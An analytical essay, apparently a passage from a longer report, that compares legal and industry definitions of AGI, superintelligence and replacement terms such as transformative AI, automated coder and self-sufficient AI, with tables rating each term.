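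Musk would have had a hard time proving that GPT-4 was AGI under the charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. His evidence in this dispute over who owned a product included a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers loosely described GPT-4 as showing "sparks" of AGI and called it an early, still incomplete version. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court decided the question, and began another in federal court that August.

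The federal case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had wrongly abandoned its nonprofit structure.

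A decision on the merits wouldn't necessarily have defined AGI either, because the remaining claims were about whether Musk's early dealings with OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, whether they had broken it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. A court could have answered these questions without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI. Judges may have commented on the term in earlier orders, but no court is known to have ruled on whether a particular system is AGI.

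A court could probably have decided what "AGI" meant in the contract if it had to. Vagueness alone doesn't make a term unusable in law. Judges apply vague phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable notice" by looking at what the parties intended, how the industry uses the words, and what other courts have decided. But "AGI" lacks the long history of decided cases that lawyers can consult for "reasonable notice", and people in the industry use it to mean different things. Microsoft and OpenAI would therefore not have known what their contract meant until a court ruled.

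### AGI in American legislation

Lawmakers have also used the term, and the two bills compared here attach very different consequences to it or to similar words. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior defence officials. The bill defines AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

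This definition leaves out physical work, as many recent ones do, and doesn't specify which humans are meant or how many tasks count as "most". Its most unusual word is "potential", because a system that can't yet match people, but might with more training or a better harness, could already count. That is reasonable for a committee whose job was to look ahead, but it would be a strange way to decide whether AGI had arrived.

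Congress created a similar committee that December, in section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act. Its members are largely the same, and its report is also due by 31 January 2027. But lawmakers renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and left out the definition of AGI, though they kept the term. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it.

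The section's list of definitions covers "artificial intelligence", by reference to a 2018 law, and "innovation ecosystem", which means a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, also notes that AGI is undefined, and that people commonly understand it as AI that could automate most job functions requiring human thought. He then quotes the definition from an earlier version of the act, which has the same wording as the one in S. 2604. An official looking for guidance would therefore find two meanings, the common one about jobs and the deleted one about cognitive tasks.

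The omission probably does little harm here, because the committee studies, plans and reports, and nobody gains or loses a legal right when a system becomes AGI. Congress used the word mainly to indicate a direction. Officials might disagree about whether a Chinese project counts as a pursuit of AGI, but they can explain their reasoning in the report.

The lack of a definition would matter much more in a law with penalties. Congress used to leave the interpretation of technical terms to government agencies, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws about AI. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision greatly weakened the agencies' authority to do this. If Congress now puts "AGI" into a binding rule without defining it, it can rely less on agency experts to settle the meaning, and a judge may have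 to.

### A ban on superintelligence

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would carry penalties. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Neither has become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range" of subjects or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

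The comparison with people is very close to the one S. 2604 used for AGI. Both definitions include systems that only match human abilities, which most people would not call superintelligent. The standard for superintelligence may even be lower than the one for AGI, since "a broad range" of tasks could be fewer than "most". A system that matched people at 40% of cognitive tasks, spread across many fields, might count as superintelligence under Sanders's bill but not as AGI under Rounds's.

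The same computer program could fit both Rounds's description of AGI and Sanders and Casar's description of superintelligence. Rounds wanted the Department of Defense to develop a strategy for adopting AGI, while Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban.

The two sponsors announced their bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The part of their definition that compares systems with humans doesn't measure whether people can control them. A system could match people across a broad range of office work and remain easy to switch off, while a much narrower one that excelled at breaking into computers might be hard to contain.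 The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the sponsors' stated concern, but it would be hard to test safely.

A prosecutor would also have to show that a system matched people across a broad range of tasks. For GPT-5.5, the prosecution could cite its high score on GDPval's office tasks, and the defence could cite its low score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, so they could strike down the ban because of this vagueness.

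It is even uncertain whether the definition uses the word "match". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the definition as covering AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields. Under that wording, a system exactly as good as people would be legal, but under the sponsors' summary it would be banned.

Besides the ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency had its staff and rules in place. For the pause, it uses a computing threshold instead of a comparison with humans. According to The Standard, the House version generally defines an advanced system for this purpose as one trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a figure the agency's head would adjust each year. The pause would have to begin before the agency could evaluate any systems, so the sponsors needed a threshold that developers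 could check themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls on their models, have an internal team check them, bring in outside auditors and make a committee of each board responsible for the process. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* do not define "super intelligence". The commitments apply to companies that develop and deploy "frontier models", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so the term in the accord's title may have no practical effect.

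An executive order that Trump signed the same day does define it. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Its opening section says today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. But the order defines "Super Intelligence" the same way an existing federal law defines "artificial intelligence".

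That meaning is extremely broad. It covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence* explains. Both a spam filter and a program that recommends films qualify. The phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*, and neither program is close to being superintelligent in that older sense.

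The order's definition applies only "for purposes of this order", so it doesn't automatically govern the accord. It is also temporary. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition that reflects the capabilities the order describes. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. The law firm adds that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one.

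Leaving the term undefined causes few problems in a voluntary promise by six named companies, because everyone knows who signed and no court will enforce the promise. But the accord says its steps might later become law, and a regulator would then have to decide whether the rules applied to a company that hadn't signed.

### Laws that count computation

Europe and California have mostly avoided comparing AI with people. Cavello and colleagues sort the definitions of AI in existing and proposed laws into four families, which almost all drafters borrow from. None of the four defines AGI. The closest is "general-purpose AI", from the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

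The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The definition requires only breadth and competence, so a model can qualify while being worse than people at everything it does. Cavello and colleagues liken narrow systems to calculators and general-purpose systems to computers. The more things a system can do, the harder it is for its developer to foresee how others will use it, which gives lawmakers a reason to regulate broad systems even if those systems are nowhere near human level.

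"Significant generality" and "a wide range" are about as vague as the words in most definitions of AGI, so the European Commission added numbers. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They exempt models that pass this threshold but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities great enough to pose "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

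California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a similar structure. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including those in later rounds of training. Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A rough calculation shows how these thresholds work. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

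6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is just over the European threshold for systemic risk and far below California's threshold for a frontier model. A developer can work out where a model falls under each law before training begins, and an inspector with access to the company's records can check the result.

| Text | Term | What decides whether it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
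| S. 2604 | Artificial general intelligence | Potential to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | Introduced July 2025 |
| Section 1535 | Artificial general intelligence | Undefined | Law since December 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by its sponsors' summary | Artificial superintelligence | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Introduced September 2026 |
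| Executive order on Super Intelligence | Super Intelligence | Anything federal law already calls artificial intelligence | In force for federal agencies |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | Significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks; more than 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | Broad training and use, and more than 10²⁶ operations | Law |

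Perhaps the greatest advantage of counting computation is that it can be done early. Nobody can tell whether a system outperforms people at most work until it has been built and tested on a great deal of work, but a rule that requires safety tests before release needs an earlier trigger. Counting computation also means regulators don't have to argue about whether to compare the system with a median adult or an expert.

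However, the number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to what it can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold.

Training totals also leave out the harness. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model, with the same training, in different harnesses. A law based only on training computation would treat the two setups identically. The sponsors of the superintelligence ban tried to cover this by including systems that somebody could "easily" modify, but a court would then have to decide what counts as easy.

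The drafters knew that a fixed number would go out of date. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. In California, a state department has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. These provisions bring back some of the judgement that deciding by number alone had removed, but only for unusual cases, and the law names who decides.

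Neither law helps much in judging how much human labour AI can do. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be a frontier model in California even if it couldn't finish most freelance projects. A product that combined several smaller models might do most office jobs without any of those models passing the threshold. A government that wanted to retrain workers or change its taxes once AI could do most paid work would learn very little from either law's definition, so it would have to measure the work.

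## The replacement terms compared

Lawmakers who count computing operations can manage without the term "AGI", but forecasters, funders and companies still need a name for the very capable AI they have in mind. They have suggested many since 2016. Some define AI by its effect on society, and others by its abilities, one job it could take over, or one consequence worth preparing for.

### Effect on society

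In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether AI could matter as much as the largest changes in history. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes "a transition comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The definition doesn't require AI to resemble a person. An AI that could only propose and design scientific experiments would qualify if it sped up technological progress enough.

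Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later transforms the world. It could itself be the main cause of such a transformation, for example as a weapon or a means of surveillance. Or, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

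The jobs-or-wages test is a fairly complete labour definition because it includes a year, a share and a cost, as the sample specification above does. It measures what an AI is able to do, whereas the rough definition measures the AI's effect, and Karnofsky acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. An AI that could do half the world's work would change little if hardly anybody used it, since, as AI Snake Oil argued, economic impact comes only with adoption.

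Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition imagined something much too small, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the original industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

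His chart conveys the scale but gives no cutoff. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compared several definitions of the term, found it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to. Timing is also a problem. Muehlhauser suggested that by 1810 most of the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been practically guaranteed, though little of it had happened, so someone alive then could not have applied the term with any confidence. This matters less to a funder deciding which subjects are important than to a government that needs to know when to act.

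### Ability

Dario Amodei has "always disliked" the term AGI, according to Gizmodo. Business Insider reports that he prefers "powerful AI" because it is free of science-fiction connotations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It can use everything a person working online can, including video, a mouse and the internet. It can work alone on a task for weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

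This makes clearer than most definitions of AGI do whom the AI is compared with, whether it must do physical work, and how autonomous it must be. It also specifies how much work the AI can do, which the others leave out. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much as ten million equally skilled people working the same hours. Without that condition, a system that could do any office job would qualify even if it were so scarce that it replaced hardly anyone.

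Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" combines several properties that may not appear at the same time. A model might outperform Nobel laureates at biology and still fail to complete a two-week assignment. The standard is also much higher than most office work requires, so a tool could replace most office staff without being powerful AI. And because "powerful" is an ordinary adjective, someone who hasn't read Amodei's essays could apply the term to any good chatbot.

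Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought the industry was too preoccupied with AGI. In 2023 he proposed a nearer target, "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can "set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention" (quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*). His test is whether an AI given $100,000 can make $1 million. To do this, the AI has to find an opportunity in online retail, design a product and find a manufacturer.

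The result would be easy to check on a bank statement, but a single success would prove little. An AI that staked the whole $100,000 on a legal, fair bet at nine to one would have a 10% chance of passing, so if 50 companies tried this, about five would pass. A fair test would need many attempts and a rule about gambling. Even then, the profit would depend on the competition. If a thousand equally good AIs sold phone cases, most would fail for reasons unrelated to ability.

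Suleyman no longer offers "artificial capable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI, and may never have done so. In January 2026 he called it the next big milestone on the way to AGI, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is meant to replace AGI outright. Goldfeder and colleagues define it as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. SAI is the only ability term that puts learning first, which is an advantage when people's jobs keep changing.

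They have three criteria for a useful definition: the goal is possible in theory, the definition is consistent with its own name, and there is a clear way to measure progress. Their objections to "AGI", described earlier, mostly rest on the first two. They think OpenAI's charter fails the third because an evaluator would have to test a system on an ever-growing set of economically valuable tasks.

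SAI has much the same problem. The set of tasks humans can do also keeps growing, so a tester would have to choose a sample. But if sampling is acceptable for SAI, it is also acceptable for paid work. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility" or set a minimum speed, so a machine that needed 80 years to learn bookkeeping would still count as adapting. Testers could use their measure to rank two systems on an agreed set of tasks, but they can't yet use it to determine whether either system is SAI.

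A similar name already has a different meaning. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, uses that phrase for a system that performs competitively on a wide variety of tasks without any "human-specified tunable hyperparameters", the settings that engineers choose for a model, such as how quickly it adjusts during training. A system that needs no such settings could still never outperform a person, and one that outperforms everybody could have needed months of tuning. Someone who hears "adaptive AI" in a talk would have to ask which meaning the speaker intended, and the reason for replacing "AGI" was to avoid such questions.

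### A particular job

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in 2024. It describes an AI that a company could take on much as it would an employee who works from home. Most people could guess this from the words alone. The phrase also covers, without jargon, several of the things a replacement for "AGI" needs to specify, because a remote worker does no physical work, needs little supervision and has to learn how the firm does things.

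The term doesn't specify how many kinds of job the AI could do. A program that could replace only bookkeepers might count, and so might one that could replace all office staff. Even a tool that did every remote job would not do most human labour, since Dingel and Neiman found that people could do only 37% of American jobs entirely from home. The term describes a very capable digital tool well, but anyone who means that the tool could do most labour has to say so separately.

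The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower, the "automated coder", which it defines as the point at which an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. That choice is easier to picture than "most cognitive tasks".

The definition is easy to misread, though, because an AI can be an automated coder without having replaced programmers. Suppose a company's programming is worth $100 million a month with engineers and no AI, $120 million with AI and no engineers, and $300 million with both. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the AI is an automated coder. But firing the engineers would cost the company $180 million a month, so it would want to keep them.

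A fixed milestone makes it easier to follow a forecaster's changes of mind. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a new version of METR's measurements and results from newer models. The definition stayed the same, so readers needn't wonder whether the date moved because the question changed, as they must with some of the surveys. The definition still calls the employer "an AGI company", but the vagueness of "AGI" does no harm there because the term only indicates what the company is trying to build.

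### Consequences that matter

Toner wants people to name the development they expect to change the world, and gives four examples. Fully automated AI research could lead to AI that improves itself very quickly. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses, presumably because it could also learn any new jobs that displaced workers might move into. Self-sufficient AI could dispense with people, because it would no longer need them to supply its electricity and chips. People should treat AI differently if it is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

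These four developments could happen in almost any order, and some might never happen. A single word for all of them would hide those differences. Her list also names each development without predicting what would follow. Someone who doubts that automated research would lead to rapid self-improvement can still agree that the research has been automated, so the names are more neutral than they might look. But "fully automated" and "as adaptable as humans" raise familiar questions about how much help is allowed and which humans are meant.

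Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out one of the four terms in detail in *Self-sufficient AI*. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died. They would have to use robots to repair power stations, mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and construct buildings to house the chips. Eventually they would need new science to cope with shortages and a changing environment. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

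Cotra chose such a dramatic scenario partly because she finds "bloodless" phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" too easy to read in different ways. An economist might take "virtually all" of 10,000 tasks to allow 1,000 exceptions, while an engineer might allow ten. Both would agree with the same sentence and not notice the difference. She instead describes the consequences that made the capability worth forecasting. She suspects that many people who say we already have AGI would find her ten-year forecast crazy, which shows how much disagreement the term "AGI" can hide.

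The same approach could work for office jobs. A forecaster could replace "AI that can perform virtually all cognitive tasks" with the claim that a typical insurance company could send its entire office staff home for a year without getting more customer complaints than usual. A reader with no training in AI could dispute that claim.

Cotra's definition is vivid but hard to apply, because nobody can run a test that begins with everyone's death. She expects a confusing period in which AI does most of the work of producing AI and nobody knows how replaceable the people still involved are. Her definition also depends on deployment, because AI that could run a power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations. She considers this an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and anyone who doesn't expect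 this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

The milestone may also come too late to be much use as a warning. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said that weaker versions would probably be more relevant to policy. One is how many people it would take to keep a given population of AI systems running, and whether they would need expertise or could simply follow the AI's instructions. Officials could watch that number fall, but they would learn little from it about office jobs, because AI could do most paid work while still depending on human electricians.

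### What happened to "superintelligence"

Toner recommends "superintelligence" for people who want a single word for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the term is as fuzzy as "AGI", but thinks superintelligence is still far enough from existing systems for the word to give a useful direction.

"Superintelligence" is a good test of whether changing the word helps, because it started with a demanding definition. In his book *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky quotes, Nick Bostrom used it for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". If the word could keep that meaning after companies adopted it, a new term for AGI might keep its meaning too.

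In June 2025 Meta put its AI teams into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that it included product teams as well as researchers, so people improving existing apps now worked under the name too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". In July he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight", as VentureBeat reported. None of this proves that Meta had changed the word's meaning, because "personal" describes who would have the AI, not how clever it would be, and a laboratory can be named after a goal it hasn't reached.

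Microsoft's use of "superintelligence" is better evidence. Suleyman, by then head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) first describes superintelligence in the usual way, as AI that goes far beyond human performance at everything. He then says Microsoft is building "humanist superintelligence", which will "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. His main example is medicine. A Microsoft system reached 85% on difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He says doctors reach about 20% at most on these cases, and he sees the result as progress towards "medical superintelligence".

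A system that is far better than doctors at diagnosis but can't draft a lease is superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, so it isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Suleyman has also defined humanist superintelligence as "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity", which specifies no level of ability beyond "advanced".

By the November announcement, the meanings of "superintelligence" had diverged so much that two news articles would have given readers very different ideas of what Microsoft was trying to build. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) defined both AGI and superintelligence as AI that can "equal or surpass human intelligence across a broad set of disciplines". On the same day, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*,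 described superintelligence as AI that might be wiser than all of humanity combined.

Politicians widened the range of meanings further in 2026. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban covers systems that merely match people, and Trump's executive order gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence", which includes spam filters. One reader of Toner's essay had already told her that misleading definitions of superintelligence were starting to appear, and that the word would end up having the same problem as "AGI".

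These examples show that prominent people use the word in incompatible ways, but not how common each meaning is or why anyone chose the word. Goldman and Kahn called the companies' rebranding "better marketing than science", much as Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI was "a very good marketing slogan". That may be right, but a company can like how a name sounds and also believe in the goal, and there are other explanations for the new names. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself until shortly before the announcement, so it had a new project that needed a name. Suleyman also said he added "humanist" to distance the project from a race to AGI.

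Whatever the motives, the word lost precision within about a year and a half of companies adopting it as a brand. Toner argues that a vague word stops giving a direction when AI gets close to what it describes. If so, any term chosen because it describes something far away, including this one, will eventually need replacing.

### The candidates side by side

The table below compares the main candidates on the choices that anyone writing a definition has to make. The two definitions of transformative AI have separate rows because they differ so much.

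| Term | Comparator | Tasks required | Physical work | Performance or learning | Autonomy | Ability or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, rough definition | None | Any, if the effect is large enough | Not required | Neither | Not required | Effect on society |
| Transformative AI, jobs-or-wages test | Workers, at similar cost | Those behind most jobs or over half of wages in 2016 | Included | Performance | Required | Ability |
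| Powerful AI | Nobel laureates | Most relevant fields | Only through machines it controls | Performance | Weeks at a time | Ability |
| Artificial capable intelligence | None | Complex tasks, such as starting a business | Others can do it | Performance | Nearly complete | Ability, shown in a real market |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Humans | All human tasks, plus other useful ones | Included | Learning | Not stated | Ability |
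| Drop-in remote worker | An employee | Those of a remote job | Left out | Both | An employee's | Ability |
| Automated coder | A company's own engineers | Software engineering | Left out | Performance | Must manage without engineers | A company's preference |
| Self-sufficient AI | None | All those needed to maintain and copy AI | Included | Both | Complete | Use |
| Superintelligence, Toner's sense | Humans | Most or all | Not stated | Neither stated | Not stated | Ability |

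The next table rates the same terms, and "AGI" without a definition, on the five tests of a good shorthand. The ratings are rough judgements for a listener who has heard the term but not studied it.

| Term | Shared meaning | Economy | Agreement in application | Support for inference | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, undefined | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Transformative AI | Poor; people imagine too little | Good | Poor until long afterwards | Good about society, poor about skills | Good |
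| Powerful AI | Poor without the essay | Fair; the definition is long | Fair | Good about computer work | Good |
| Artificial capable intelligence | Poor | Fair | Good, with enough trials | Poor beyond business | Good |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Fair | Fair | Poor until someone sets tasks and a speed | Good about changing jobs | Fair |
| Drop-in remote worker | Good | Good | Fair | Good about office jobs | Good |
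| Automated coder | Fair; people may assume layoffs | Good | Fair; the company knows best | Good about software only | Good |
| Self-sufficient AI | Good | Good | Fair; nobody can run the test | Good about survival, poor about jobs | Good |
| Superintelligence | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |

People agree most on the meaning of terms that describe something they can picture, but these terms achieve that clarity by covering less. None of them is a short name for a digital tool that could do most human labour. The jobs-or-wages test for "transformative AI" comes closest to that idea, but few people who hear the term would guess that it includes such a test.

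### One system, two verdicts

Imagine an AI that does most office work as well as the current staff, without help and for less than their pay. Its developer trained it on every office job that existed at the time, but it can't learn a job created since then, no matter how often a manager explains what to do. Suppose also that the tasks it can do accounted for 52% of the world's wages in 2016.

This system is transformative AI by Karnofsky's jobs-or-wages test, because 52% is more than half and the test has no learning requirement, but it isn't Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence by Goldfeder and colleagues' definition, because people can learn some jobs that it can't. The answers differ because the terms have different criteria, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the system.

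Which verdict is more useful depends on the decision. A finance minister worried about income tax revenue over the next three years should care about the 52%. A school-leaver choosing a career should care more about the AI's inability to learn, because people who lost their jobs to it could move into new kinds of work that it couldn't learn. They might not be safe for long, though, if the developer released a new version every year, trained on the latest jobs. Customers would then see a product that learned slowly, and a person who could master a new role in three months would have a head start of up to nine months.

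The assumed 52% was generous, since even in the United States the jobs that people can do at home account for only 46% of wages. If the AI's share were 41%, it would fail the jobs-or-wages test, but it could still be transformative by Karnofsky's rough definition if companies adopted it and society changed enough. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the AI is transformative because they are using different definitions from the same essay.

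### One new word, several milestones, or the old word defined

The case for a single successor is that public discussion needs a short name, and a single term lets newspapers, voters and ministers follow one debate instead of five. A new term also comes without 20 years of conflicting meanings, so people can learn the definition along with the name. Amodei's "powerful AI" shows how this could work, since he has repeated the same detailed description from one essay to the next.

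The main drawback of a new word is that wide use would undermine it, because the more people used it, the less any one of them could control its meaning. Judging by "superintelligence", this could happen quickly. AI's abilities would also still be uneven, so if the word required several abilities that arrived years apart, people would argue about partial cases just as they do now.

Using several named milestones would account for uneven progress. A forecaster could predict that AI will automate coding by 2028 but won't match human adaptability until 2040, and be right about one and wrong about the other. People who disagreed could identify which milestone they disagreed about. Governments could also set a separate policy for each milestone, so they could prepare for office job losses without first deciding whether AI was conscious.

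Specialists can distinguish half a dozen milestones, but most people won't learn them, and every research group can invent more. The milestones also reflect what their inventors worry about. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, so she chose self-sufficiency, while a trade union would choose something else. A change that nobody has named might get little attention.

Keeping "AGI" with a stated definition requires the least effort. The term already appears in forecasts, company plans and an American law, so keeping it lets readers find and compare older material. In a joint essay in Asterisk, people with opposing views of AI's future agreed on a definition of "strong AGI" and made progress with it. Writers can also choose a definition that suits their subject, such as a wage test in a paper about employment or a learning test in one about research.

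The definition tends to get lost when other people repeat the claim. *agi (disambiguation)* describes how news articles spell out the abbreviation and add a phrase such as "AI better than humans at cognitive tasks" without further explanation. Readers are left with the term, a gloss that may not match the original definition, and whatever they already thought the term meant. Careful definitions also exclude more than their short names suggest. Togelius's economic definition excludes physical work, anything people haven't found a way to charge for, and anything that isn't easy to describe as a task. A headline saying that AGI had arrived by that definition would probably mention none of these exclusions.
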